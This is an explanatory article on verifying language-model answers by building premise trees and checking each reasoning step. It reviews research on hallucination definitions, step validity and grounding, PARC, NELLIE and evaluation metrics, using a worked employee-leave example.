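# Checking a language model's answer by tracing its reasoning back to premises

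## What it means to check an answer back to its premises

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes about as fluently when its answer is wrong as when it is right. One way to check an answer is to work backward from it. The checker asks what would have to be true for the answer to follow, then asks the same about each of those premises, and stops at premises that a person or program can compare with a document, a known fact or a concrete case. The idea goes back to medical programs of the 1970s, and language models have made it possible to try it on ordinary sentences.

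### False statements and unsupported ones

Researchers have used "hallucination", the usual word for a fluent error, to mean different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. People working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models began answering questions without a document, the word increasingly came to mean a factual error.

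Their example shows how much these senses differ. A prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because the reply is true. Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination assumes a reference for what is true and a policy for conflicts between sources, and that a claim checked against the reference can be true, false or unknown.

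The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes "factuality hallucination", which conflicts with world knowledge, from "faithfulness hallucination", which strays from the prompt or from retrieved material. In the broad sense, then, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the source it should be based on.

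Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express the distinction in formulas. Here R is a reference answer and c is one statement in the model's answer. The faithfulness test flags the answer if R fails to support some c (R ⊭ c). The factual test flags it only if R contradicts some c (R ⊨ ¬c), or if some c is a specific, checkable detail that is untrue. If the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the reference is just "Jon Fosse", both tests pass "Jon Fosse", and both flag "Haruki Murakami" and "Jon Fosse, a Dane". Only the faithfulness test flags "Jon Fosse, a Norwegian", which is true but goes beyond the reference.

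### The Dana case and the terms it needs

Someone asks an AI assistant whether Dana, an employee with 14 months' service, qualifies for a company's 16 weeks of leave. The assistant answers that Dana does, because full-time staff need 12 months' service and Dana has 14. Both facts are correct, since the 12-month rule is in the staff handbook and the 14 months come from the question. But the handbook requires 18 months for part-time staff, so the answer is right only if Dana works full time, and nothing available shows whether Dana does.

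A claim is a single statement from a model's answer that can be true or false, such as "Dana qualifies for 16 weeks". A premise is a statement that a claim depends on. A rule is an if-then statement under which certain premises together imply a conclusion, such as "if someone works full time and has 12 months' service, that person qualifies". Dana's length of service is a case fact, which is specific to this user's question, whereas the rule applies to everyone. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true.

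A premise tree puts the claim at the root and the premises that imply it below, with their own premises below those. For Dana it might look like this:

- Dana qualifies for 16 weeks of leave.
  - Full-time staff qualify after 12 months' service. (In the handbook.)
  - Dana has 14 months' service. (In the question.)
  - Dana works full time. (No source.)

The bottom lines are leaves, which are premises that the checker does not expand further and must check directly. The checker could expand the last one into further premises, for instance "Dana's contract is for 38 hours a week" and "the company counts 35 hours or more as full time", but both would then need a source. Some authors build the tree from reasoning that a model has already written. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a prompt headed "Premise Tree Construction" to have GPT-5 pick out the smallest set of earlier steps that each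 step relies on.

### Valid steps and grounded premises

Logicians have long distinguished between whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises and whether those premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It defines an argument as sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

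*Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) applies a version of this to the step-by-step reasoning of language models. Step i has premises p₁ to pₙ and a conclusion cᵢ. The step is valid if the premises yield the conclusion (p₁, …, pₙ ⊢ cᵢ), whether or not the premises are true. It is grounded if every premise comes either from the text the model received or from the conclusion of an earlier step. A step is sound if it is both valid and grounded, and a chain is sound if all its steps are. This is weaker than the philosopher's soundness in one respect, because a grounded premise needs only a source, and the source can be wrong. If the company changed its leave policy last month and nobody updated the handbook, an argument that is sound in this sense can still end in a false conclusion.

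As the assistant wrote it, the Dana answer has grounded premises but an invalid step. Adding the premise "Dana works full time" would make the step valid, but that premise has no source. Both versions rely on the same unsupported assumption, and a checker that tested only whether premises have sources, or only whether steps are valid, would miss it in one of them.

Sadeddine and Suchanek illustrate both faults in one short chain. According to the text, every game in a certain Top List either won critical acclaim or sold a million units, and "Legend of Zelda" is in the list but did not win acclaim, so it must have sold a million units. The model's chain reaches this correct answer through two faulty steps. The first is that critics acclaimed the game, which does not follow from the text and contradicts it. The second applies a rule, found nowhere in the text, that acclaimed games sell a million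 units.

In their annotated collection of 5,194 steps, many steps pass one test and fail the other. When they deleted premises from correct proofs, every remaining premise was still grounded, but only 49% of the steps were valid. Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, showed the opposite failure on one set of logic puzzles: 69% of its steps were valid but only 59% were grounded, so at least a tenth were valid inferences from a premise with no source.

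Newer models make both kinds of error too. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) sorted the reasoning errors of ten models by type and found that the type depended heavily on the task. On questions from logic exams, at least 98% were errors of inference. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, at least 97% were mishandled evidence. In their test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one bad step still reached the right final answer, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct. They chose that set for being hard to judge, and the share in everyday use could be quite different.

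*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) tests each step against only the premises its writer cited. It then rechecks a failed step against everything in the original problem, because the writer may only have forgotten to cite something. The assistant's step would pass the recheck if a contract on file gave Dana's hours as full time, but there is no such contract, so the step fails both tests. The paper also requires the chain as a whole to establish the answer, since a series of valid steps can reach a different conclusion.

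### From expert systems to entailment trees

A group at Stanford began developing MYCIN in the early 1970s to advise physicians on choosing antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules taken from specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its knowledge as mostly if-then rules, and uses "premise" for the if-part. Given "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", a program can start from A and derive C. MYCIN mainly worked in the other direction, a method called backward chaining. To determine whether C was true, it searched for a rule that concludes C, which led to B, and then for a rule that concludes B, which led to A. It then had to determine whether A was true.

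The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* summarizes the procedure. To prove a goal, the program first looks for it among the known facts. If it is not there, the program finds a rule that concludes it and tries to prove each of that rule's conditions. If no rule concludes it, the program asks the user. For the leave question, the program would have ended up asking about Dana's hours.

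Expert systems were limited by their rules. *NELLIE*, by Weir, Clark and Van Durme, describes these systems as able to explain their decisions but expensive and brittle, and presents a successor in which a language model writes the rules.

In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) applied the structure to plain sentences. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, contains 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions, with 5,881 steps in total. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. A typical step combines "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected" with "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" to conclude that a light wave will be reflected when it hits a mirror. Each step had to be something "a person would typically infer", which is a looser standard than strict entailment. It allows the kind of everyday assumption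 that makes the Dana answer wrong, such as assuming that an employee works full time.

Dalvi and colleagues also trained T5, a language model of that period, to produce such trees. It matched the reference tree completely for 35% of questions when given exactly the right leaves, but for only 2.9% when it had to work from a whole corpus of science facts. The scoring was harsh, since the same leaves can often form more than one valid tree. When people rated 50 of the trees built from the right leaves, they accepted 58%. Still, much of the difficulty lay in finding the leaves, and the search step retrieved only about two thirds of the sentences needed. A smaller experiment, together with a fix they suggested for it, already contained most of the modern procedure. They had a model generate one level of the tree at a time, so that a user could pick a premise and ask what it rested on. The model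 sometimes made up false premises, so they suggested running each one through a fact-checker and generating a new explanation if it failed.

### Three ways to check the same answer

A premise-tree check lists the premises a claim needs, tests whether they entail the claim, and looks for a source for each leaf premise. On the Dana answer, it should list "Dana works full time" as a premise and find no source for it. The entailment test can use a language model, a logic solver, or a scenario in which Dana works part time. The verdict shows where the reasoning fails, so a reader can see that Dana's hours are the problem and ask about them. The check takes many more model calls than the alternatives, and a mistake in building the tree can make the verdict wrong.

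A single-pass self-check asks a model once whether the answer is right. The model replies with yes or no, or with a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. This requires only one call to the model. A strong model may point out that Dana's hours are missing, but the procedure doesn't require it to list the premises. If it replies only "correct", the reader has no reasoning to inspect.

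A retrieval-based check splits the answer into claims, searches for documents that bear on each, and compares them. This works well for the 12-month rule, which is in the handbook. The conclusion about Dana is harder to check because no document states it. A strict check marks it unsupported, as it would any correct inference that nobody had written down. A lenient check may accept the passage granting 16 weeks to full-time staff as close enough. More generally, Pham and colleagues point out that such methods evaluate what a model concludes but not how it reasons.

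### Precision, recall and AUROC

Precision and recall are two ways to compare how well these checks find false claims. Suppose a set of answers contains 20 claims, 5 of them false, and a checker flags 6 claims, 4 of which are false. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 4 out of 6, or 67%. Recall is the share of false claims that the checker caught, 4 out of 5, or 80%. Either number alone is easy to inflate. For example, a checker that flags all 20 claims has 100% recall but only 25% precision. Many papers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 73% for the first checker.

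Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 300 answers by the small model Mistral-7B, 153 of which a human annotator had marked as hallucinated. Under a prompt that applied the faithfulness test, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 hallucinated answers but also wrongly flagged 144 of the other 147, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 52%. Under a prompt about factual correctness, it missed 17 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 40 others, for a recall of 89% and a precision of 77%. The judge and the answers were the same both times, and the difference came mainly from how each prompt defined hallucination.

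The meaning of precision also depends on which steps a paper counts as positives. Sadeddine and Suchanek count good steps as positives, so their precision is the share of approved steps that are good, and a "false positive" is a bad step that was approved.

A checker that gives scores has no single precision or recall until someone picks a cutoff. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cutoff because it depends only on how the scores rank the statements. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false statement is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Suppose two false statements get confidence scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and three true ones get 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Of the six pairs of one false and one true statement, the false one has the lower confidence in all but one (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about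 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A checker can have a good AUROC but poor precision if false statements are rare. Suppose that, at some cutoff, a checker catches 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If half of all statements are false, 90% of the statements it flags are false. If only 10 in 1,000 are false, it catches 9 of them but also flags 99 true statements, so its precision is about 8%.

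## Finding the claims and premises in reasoning already written

If a model has written out its reasoning, the checker can look for premises in that text before inventing any. The written steps may not be the ones the model relied on, but they are the reasons presented to the reader, so checking whether they are sound is still useful. The checker splits the text into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, removes anything that can't be checked, and links each step to the earlier steps it uses.

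### From sentences to claims

Suppose the assistant had written, "If Dana works full time, 14 months' service is enough for 16 weeks of leave." This sentence is a rule and should stay whole. Splitting it would give two claims, "Dana works full time" and "14 months' service is enough for 16 weeks of leave", neither of which the assistant asserted. The first states a condition as fact, and the second drops the condition, which makes it false for part-time staff.

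Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a method that processes an answer sentence by sentence. A language model first keeps only the part of the sentence that evidence could confirm or refute. It then looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "they" or "next year", and drops the whole sentence if the question and nearby text don't make the meaning clear. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims, putting any context it added in brackets so readers can see what it inferred.

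Missing context can be hard to spot. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles. The claim seems complete on its own, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI and mark it false. They therefore test whether adding the missing context would change the verdict. They also show that a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. If a claim calls Miller "an architect" instead of "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", a search could confirm it with a different Miller who designs buildings.

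In a comparison of four extraction methods, all using GPT-4o, on answers from Microsoft Copilot, the source text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims and 89% of those from the lowest-scoring other method. Claimify's claims covered 88% of the checkable details in the sentences. *VERISCORE* (2024), which prompts the model to skip advice, fiction and opinion, included fewer uncheckable details but covered only 56% of the checkable ones.

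Pronouns cause a simpler problem. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) split a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 "and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". The second claim begins with "He". The set of claims still passes a test that every name appears somewhere in it, because the first claim contains "Albert Einstein". The problem shows up only when each claim is tested alone. But *Molecular Facts* (2024) points out that adding context has a drawback, because the more facts a claim contains, the harder it is to tell from a failed check which one is wrong.

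Splitting a text into claims has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could eventually yield "California exists". In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of claims affected fact-checking. An older prompt produced an average of 23 claims per input, some as trivial as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", and its verdicts had an F1 of 65.5%. Their own trained model produced 8 claims and reached 71.8%. A third method produced fewer than 2 and caught only 8% of the unsupported long answers from Copilot. The methods also differed in training, so the number of claims explains only part of the gap.

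When checking reasoning, the checker should keep some sentences that an ordinary fact-checker would rightly discard. For example, "Suppose Dana works part time" matches no document, but later steps may depend on it, so the checker should label it as an assumption. It can safely remove only remarks that no later step uses, such as "let's think about this carefully".

### Linking each step to the steps it uses

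Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give a definition of the links. They write F(s | P) = 1 if a checker can tell from the statements in P whether step s is correct, and 0 if it can't. The premises of step sᵢ are a set Pᵢ of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, so the premises are enough to check the step.
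- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ, so the checker needs each of them.

In practice, a language model identifies the premises of each step. Mukherjee and colleagues tried asking the model once per step for the full list, and asking about each pair of steps separately. The pairwise method needs far more calls and did worse overall. With GPT-4o on correct solutions to grade-school problems, pairwise questions raised recall from 94% to 99% but cut precision from 89% to 75%, because the model often counted a premise's own premises as direct premises of the step.

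Later prompts address this and other mistakes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tells the model to list only direct links, give each a confidence score, and omit any that score below 0.3. *When the Chain Breaks* numbers the question as step 0, so that it can be a premise like any other. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) lets the model give an empty list of premises for a step that only reads a fact from a supplied document, and tells it not to invent steps.

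A model may also tidy up the reasoning as it extracts it, removing the errors the checker is looking for. The prompt in *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) therefore includes the instruction "Do not correct mistakes in the source". The model returns only the number of each step, and a program copies the original wording, errors included.

The links turn the chain into a graph, with arrows running from premises to the steps that use them. The arrows only run forward, so the graph has no loops, which makes it a directed acyclic graph. Following the arrows back from the answer gives its premise tree, though this isn't strictly a tree because one step can support several later ones.

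### Checking a chain with one error

Mukherjee and colleagues call the result a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain, or PARC. They have a language model check each step twice, first alone for a mathematical error and then with only its premises for logical inconsistency. They call either fault a "native error". A program then goes through the graph and marks every otherwise correct step that has a faulty premise as an "accumulation error".

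Suppose a club has 400 dollars and buys 6 tents at 45 dollars each and 8 lamps at 12 dollars each. A user asks what the order costs and how much money is left, and a model writes five steps:

| Step | Text | Premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tents cost 6 × 45 = 270. | Question | Correct |
| 2 | The lamps cost 8 × 12 = 86. | Question | New error |
| 3 | The order costs 270 + 86 = 356. | Steps 1 and 2 | Inherited error |
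| 4 | After buying the tents, the club has 400 − 270 = 130. | Question, step 1 | Correct |
| 5 | After buying the lamps, it has 130 − 86 = 44. | Steps 2 and 4 | Inherited error |

Step 2 is wrong because 8 × 12 is 96. Steps 3 and 5 are valid, because their arithmetic follows from their premises, but both use the wrong cost of the lamps. Step 4 comes after the error but doesn't depend on it, so it doesn't need to be redone. Correcting step 2 changes the order total to 366 dollars and the money left to 34 dollars.

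Now suppose the model misses the link from step 2 to step 5. A strict checker finds no source for the 86 and reports a new error at step 5, although that step adds no mistake of its own. A lenient checker confirms that 130 − 86 is 44 and that step 4 is correct, so it approves the wrong final answer. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore consider recall the most important measure of the links.

They regard an extra link as harmless because it doesn't prevent anyone from checking the step. An extra link is harmless in the first two tests, but it can cause an error in the third. If the model wrongly listed step 3 as a premise of step 4, the program would mark step 4 as an inherited error.

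### The PERL dataset and the results by model

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL (Premises and ERrors identification in Language models). They took problems from four collections, including GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and had Llama 3.1 8B write step-by-step solutions. From each collection, they sampled about 50 solutions with right final answers and 50 with wrong ones. GPT-4o then inserted errors into the solutions with right answers and changed the later steps to match.

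PERL has 607 reasoning chains, of which 203 are correct, 214 contain natural errors and 190 contain planted ones. Of the 3,639 steps, 764 contain new errors and 741 inherit an error from an earlier step. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference premises and error labels. Two authors inspected 71 samples and disagreed with the premises in 4 and the error labels in 5, so some of the reference annotations are wrong.

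All seven models tested are now old. In the table below, recall is the share of reference premises that the model found. Accuracy is the share of steps it correctly labeled as right, newly wrong or inheriting an error, averaged over chains. The first accuracy figure is for a model that saw all the earlier steps, and the second is for one that saw only the premises it had picked.

| Model | Premise recall, GSM8K / MATH | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, MATH |
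|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% / 82% | 58.6% → 64.5% | 60.2% → 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% / 97% | 71.4% → 81.9% | 69.8% → 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% / 60% | 54.9% → 69.7% | 56.3% → 66.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% / 89% | 63.6% → 79.4% | 65.1% → 75.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | not given | 63.1% → 80.6% | 67.5% → 77.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% / 69% | 66.7% → 72.3% | 63.0% → 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94% / 90% | 68.5% → 79.8% | 66.5% → 76.5% |

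The paper's abstract reports 90% recall for open models and a gain of 6 to 16 points in finding errors. Those figures describe the larger models fairly well. Across all four collections, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 17.

Mukherjee and colleagues say fewer premises help because irrelevant text distracts models on math problems and because a model that sees a whole solution tends to approve each step. With all the earlier steps in view, Qwen 2.5 7B labeled every step of the correct GSM8K chains correctly but only 41% of the steps in chains with natural errors. Seeing fewer premises made models more likely to reject steps, sometimes including correct ones. On correct MATH chains, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 91% to 51%.

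Much of the improvement was on inherited errors. On GSM8K chains with natural errors, GPT-4o's accuracy on inherited errors rose from 13% with the full context to 45% with PARC, while its accuracy on new errors rose only from 48% to 55%. PARC has a built-in advantage on inherited errors because a program labels them from the graph, whereas the comparison model had to identify them itself.

The accuracy of the premise links may matter less than the headline result suggests. Qwen 2.5 7B missed over a third of the premises on GSM8K, yet it scored 69.7% with both its own links and the reference links. PARC also uses separate questions to check arithmetic and logic, while the comparison prompt has the model choose one of four labels. That difference could by itself explain some of the gain.

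Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. GPT-4o with PARC labeled 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K chains with planted errors, compared with 65% in chains with natural errors. Tests that use only planted errors probably make checkers look better than they are.

### Deciding where an error began

Other researchers label the steps after an error differently. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first wrong step, because a correct calculation with a wrong number is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. This makes the labels less ambiguous, but in the lamp example it would discard step 4, which is correct. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) marks a later step wrong only if it uses the earlier error to advance the reasoning, for instance to rule out an answer. A step that only restates the error still counts as correct.

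Both PARC and these labeling rules rely on someone recognizing the first bad step, but an early mistake may look fine until a later step exposes it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) presents a method that uses the later steps as evidence. It checks the whole chain coarsely, splits only the unclear parts into finer steps, and then compares the suspect steps to decide which introduced the error and which carried it forward.

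### How much to check at once

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the size of the unit being checked and the amount of context as two separate choices. The unit can be a single calculation or a "node block", such as a paragraph. The context can be just the direct premises or everything checked so far. The method always checks premises before the steps that use them, and it stops at the first error.

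One test of checking reasoning in small units used number triangles. A program started with a row of four-digit numbers, added each neighboring pair to make the next row, and continued until one number was left. In half of the triangles, it changed one digit in one sum. Qwen 2.5 72B then checked the triangles, and its score was the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions it approved and the share of faulty ones in which it found the first error. On triangles with eight starting numbers, which require 28 additions, it scored 49.5% when it checked the whole triangle at once and 98.1% when it checked each addition separately. The two methods scored about the same on triangles with two starting numbers, which require only one addition.

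Ordinary prose is harder to divide neatly. ProcessBench is a collection of written math solutions in which people have marked the first error. Fang and colleagues checked these solutions one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs as context. On olympiad problems, Qwen 2.5 32B's score rose from 35.9% to 65.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 46.0% to 60.5%. However, the share of correct olympiad solutions that Llama approved fell from 90% to 65%. Llama's score on GSM8K didn't change.

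Fang and colleagues also report higher scores than PARC, for example 72.7% against 66.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B on MATH. They conclude that picking out a minimal set of premises is too fragile for loosely written reasoning. However, they took PARC's figures from replies to PARC's reviewers instead of running it themselves, which weakens the comparison. The two papers may also conflict less than they seem to, because showing the full context may only be a problem once it contains an error. Fang and colleagues stop at the first error, so the context should contain only approved paragraphs. In PERL the checker continues past the error, and the full context then includes false statements.

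### How reliable the links are in newer models

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tests whether models can identify the links between reasoning steps. It uses 2,417 questions that require combining facts from several passages, each with a reference graph of smaller questions, their answers and the links between them. In the easiest setting, the model received the smaller questions and answers and had to supply the links. Strong models could almost always link these clearly stated steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced all the links exactly for 98.6% of questions and GPT-5 for 96.7%, while the older Llama 3.1 70B did so for 77.8%.

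Models had more trouble when they also had to work out the steps. Given only the question and the passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the reference links, GPT-5 81% and Llama 3.1 70B 61%. On questions that needed four steps, Claude recovered 81% and Llama 34%. Some of these misses may be harmless, since there can be more than one sensible way to break a question into steps.

Llama's most common linking mistake, found in 19% of its graphs, was to skip an intermediate step and link an earlier step directly to a later one, often the final question. An error in the skipped step then has no path to the answer, so a program that traces inherited errors would miss it.

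Liu, Fu and Wu also measured how much wrong links matter. They had Llama 3.1 70B sample answers to each smaller question and passed the resulting probabilities along the links to get a confidence score for the final answer. On 446 questions where Llama's own graph had no loops or dead ends but still differed from the reference, using Llama's links instead of the reference links lowered the F1 of the answers from 65.7% to 59.9% and the AUROC of the confidence scores from 0.755 to 0.738. When they instead showed the model the graph in its prompt, wrong links hardly affected the answers. On the full set of questions, putting the correct graph in the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.764, about the same as the 0.766 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning without it, while passing probabilities along the correct links gave 0.795.

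The correct graph also helped locate the original mistake. Liu, Fu and Wu defined this as the first wrong step whose premises were all correct, which PARC calls a native error. Among questions that Llama 3.1 70B got wrong, the intermediate step with the lowest confidence was the original mistake 70% of the time.

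## Expanding a claim into a tree of premises

If the assistant had replied only "Yes, Dana qualifies for 16 weeks", there would be no written reasoning to check. The checker would first have to work out what the answer depends on, usually by asking a language model to write the premises. A model can write premises for almost any claim, including a false one. In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) had an early version of their system explain wrong answers to science questions. For "A rabbit has six legs", it generated the premises "A rabbit is an animal" and "Animals have six legs". Generated premises therefore give a claim little support until the checker has tested them.

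### Backward chaining with generated rules

The procedure is the backward chaining of the old expert systems, except that a model writes each rule when it is needed.

```
prove(claim, depth, path):
    if a known fact entails the claim:
        return that fact
    if depth = limit, or the claim is already in path:
        return "no proof found"
    for each pair of premises (p1, p2) that the model proposes:
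        if p1 and p2 together entail the claim:
            t1 = prove(p1, depth + 1, path + claim)
            t2 = prove(p2, depth + 1, path + claim)
            if t1 and t2 are both proofs:
                return the claim with t1 and t2 below it
    return "no proof found"
```

The "path" is the list of claims that the search is currently trying to prove. Without it, the search could use the claim that Dana is on the full-time payroll to prove that Dana works full time, and then use that conclusion to prove the payroll claim. *ReEfBench* (2026) gives a similar procedure with a time limit. The procedure tries the routes with the fewest intermediate statements first and abandons a route as soon as one of its premises fails.

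Two premises per step are enough even for a rule with three premises, because the rule can be split into two nested steps. The first premise and an intermediate statement imply the claim, and the other two premises imply the intermediate statement. Short rules are also easier to judge. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?*, asked GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 models whether if-then rules were correct, and all three did worse as the number of conditions rose from one to four. People also did worse, but their decline was less steep.

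"No proof found" doesn't mean the claim is false, because the facts may be incomplete or the model may not have thought of the right premises. The method in *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unproven claims from false ones. It also works backward from the conclusion, using premises supplied with the question. It returns "true" if a premise entails the current statement, "false" if a premise contradicts it, and "unknown" if it reaches the step limit first. A checker can get a similar three-way verdict from the pseudocode above by running the search twice, once on the claim and once on its negation.

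### Expanding the Dana claim

The known facts are the handbook's two rules (12 months' service for full-time staff, 18 for part-time staff) and Dana's 14 months. No single fact entails "Dana qualifies for 16 weeks of leave", so the model has to propose premises. A search might go like this:

1. The model proposes "Full-time staff qualify after 12 months' service" and "Dana has 14 months' service". Both are known facts, but both would still be true if Dana worked part time, so they don't entail the claim. The checker rejects the pair.
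2. The model proposes "All staff qualify after 12 months' service" and "Dana has 14 months' service". These do entail the claim, but the handbook contradicts the first one, so the search finds no proof of it.
3. The model proposes "Full-time staff qualify after 12 months' service" and "Dana is a full-time employee with at least 12 months' service". These entail the claim, and the first is in the handbook. The checker expands the second.
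4. The model splits it into "Dana has at least 12 months' service", which follows from the 14 months in the question, and "Dana works full time", which no known fact entails.
5. The checker expands "Dana works full time" into premises about contract hours, finds no source for those either, and reaches the depth limit.

The unfinished tree looks like this:

- Dana qualifies for 16 weeks of leave.
  - Full-time staff qualify after 12 months' service. (In the handbook.)
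  - Dana is a full-time employee with at least 12 months' service.
    - Dana has at least 12 months' service. (Follows from the question.)
    - Dana works full time. (No source.)

The pseudocode would discard this tree and return "no proof found". A practical checker should keep it, because the unsupported leaf shows what someone needs to ask Dana. The route through the part-time rule fails whatever Dana answers, since that rule requires 18 months. A search for a proof that Dana does not qualify would also fail, because "Dana works part time" is unsupported too, so the right verdict is "unknown".

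A more lenient entailment test would have accepted the pair in step 1, ended the search there and confirmed the assistant's mistake.

### How NELLIE searches for a proof

NELLIE, which Weir and colleagues presented in 2024 as a successor to expert systems, uses this procedure to answer multiple-choice science questions. Its facts come from WorldTree, a collection of about 9,000 short sentences such as "a bird is an animal". NELLIE turns each answer option into a statement, searches for proofs of each statement, and picks the option with the best-scoring proof. If it finds no proof of any option, it gives no answer.

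The search follows three general rules, which Weir and colleagues call meta-rules because they describe how to find or generate the specific ones. Here h is the statement to prove:

1. Retrieve a fact f. If f entails h, then f proves h.
2. Generate two premises, p₁ and p₂. If they entail h together, try to prove both.
3. Retrieve a fact to serve as p₁ and generate only p₂. If they entail h together, try to prove p₂.

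NELLIE tries the first meta-rule before the others, so it generates premises only after failing to find a fact that settles the claim. It also treats the setup of the question as a fact, which is how Dana's 14 months would enter the search in the leave example.

A statement has many valid proofs, but few of them end in sentences that WorldTree contains. NELLIE guides the model toward these sentences in two ways. The third meta-rule starts from a retrieved fact, so the model only has to generate the other half of the step. NELLIE also uses a set of 150 templates that match the phrasing of WorldTree's tables, such as "___ is a kind of ___" and "___ is a source of ___". To choose among them, it finds similar training questions and uses the templates of the facts that support their answers. At each step, NELLIE generates about 120 candidate pairs: 40 with no guidance, 40 with templates and 40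 that start from a retrieved fact.

Most of these candidates are poor, so the pairs go through several filters. Trained classifiers judge whether the two premises entail h. A "self-ask" filter has the model give a confidence score for each premise and discards the pair if either score is below 0.5. The strictness of the entailment filters was one of the settings that mattered most. NELLIE found many bad proofs when the threshold was too low and no proofs at all when it was too high.

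A proof's score is the score of its weakest part. If S(p) is the score of a premise and e is the confidence that the two premises entail h, then

S(h) = min(S(p₁), S(p₂), e).

For a premise that matches a fact, S is the confidence that the fact entails it. Suppose the premises score 0.95 and 0.90 but the step from them to h scores 0.60. The proof then scores 0.60, the lowest of the three, and better evidence for the premises can't raise it. Further steps can't raise a score either, so NELLIE can speed up the search by dropping a branch once any part of it scores below the best proof so far. One drawback is that a proof with one doubtful step scores the same as a proof with five equally doubtful ones.

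### NELLIE's results

Weir and colleagues compared NELLIE with Entailer, which also builds trees by backward chaining but doesn't require the leaves to match any source. They tested Entailer with 3 billion parameters, the same size as NELLIE's generator, and with 11 billion. These models are small and old by current standards. The table gives the share of questions each system answered correctly.

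| System | EntailmentBank questions | WorldTree questions |
|---|---|---|
| NELLIE, 3 billion | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Entailer, 3 billion, up to three levels | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Entailer, 3 billion, one level | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Entailer, 11 billion, up to three levels | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Entailer, 11 billion, one level | 71.1% | 74.1% |

NELLIE nearly matched a model almost four times its size while grounding its proofs in real facts. On EntailmentBank, it beat the three-level version of the same-sized Entailer by 23 points, but it beat the version that expanded each claim once by only 6.5. Entailer at this size apparently got worse when it built deeper trees from its own premises.

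Guidance from retrieved facts helped NELLIE more than templates did. Removing the guidance lowered its score by 3 to 4 points, while removing the templates lowered it by 1 to 1.5. The contents of the fact store mattered more than either. The questions in OpenBookQA also need everyday facts, such as "a suit of armor is made of metal", and adding those facts to the store raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points without retraining.

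Weir and colleagues inspected 50 of the trees behind correct answers and accepted 39 (78%). Most of the other 11 left something out at one step. If that rate held for all of the correct answers, NELLIE gave a right answer with an acceptable proof for only about 56% of the EntailmentBank questions.

They also sorted 136 wrong answers by cause. The most common was that NELLIE had found no proof of the correct option, so a flawed proof of another option could win. This is a reason not to treat a failed search as evidence against a claim.

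### False conclusions from true facts

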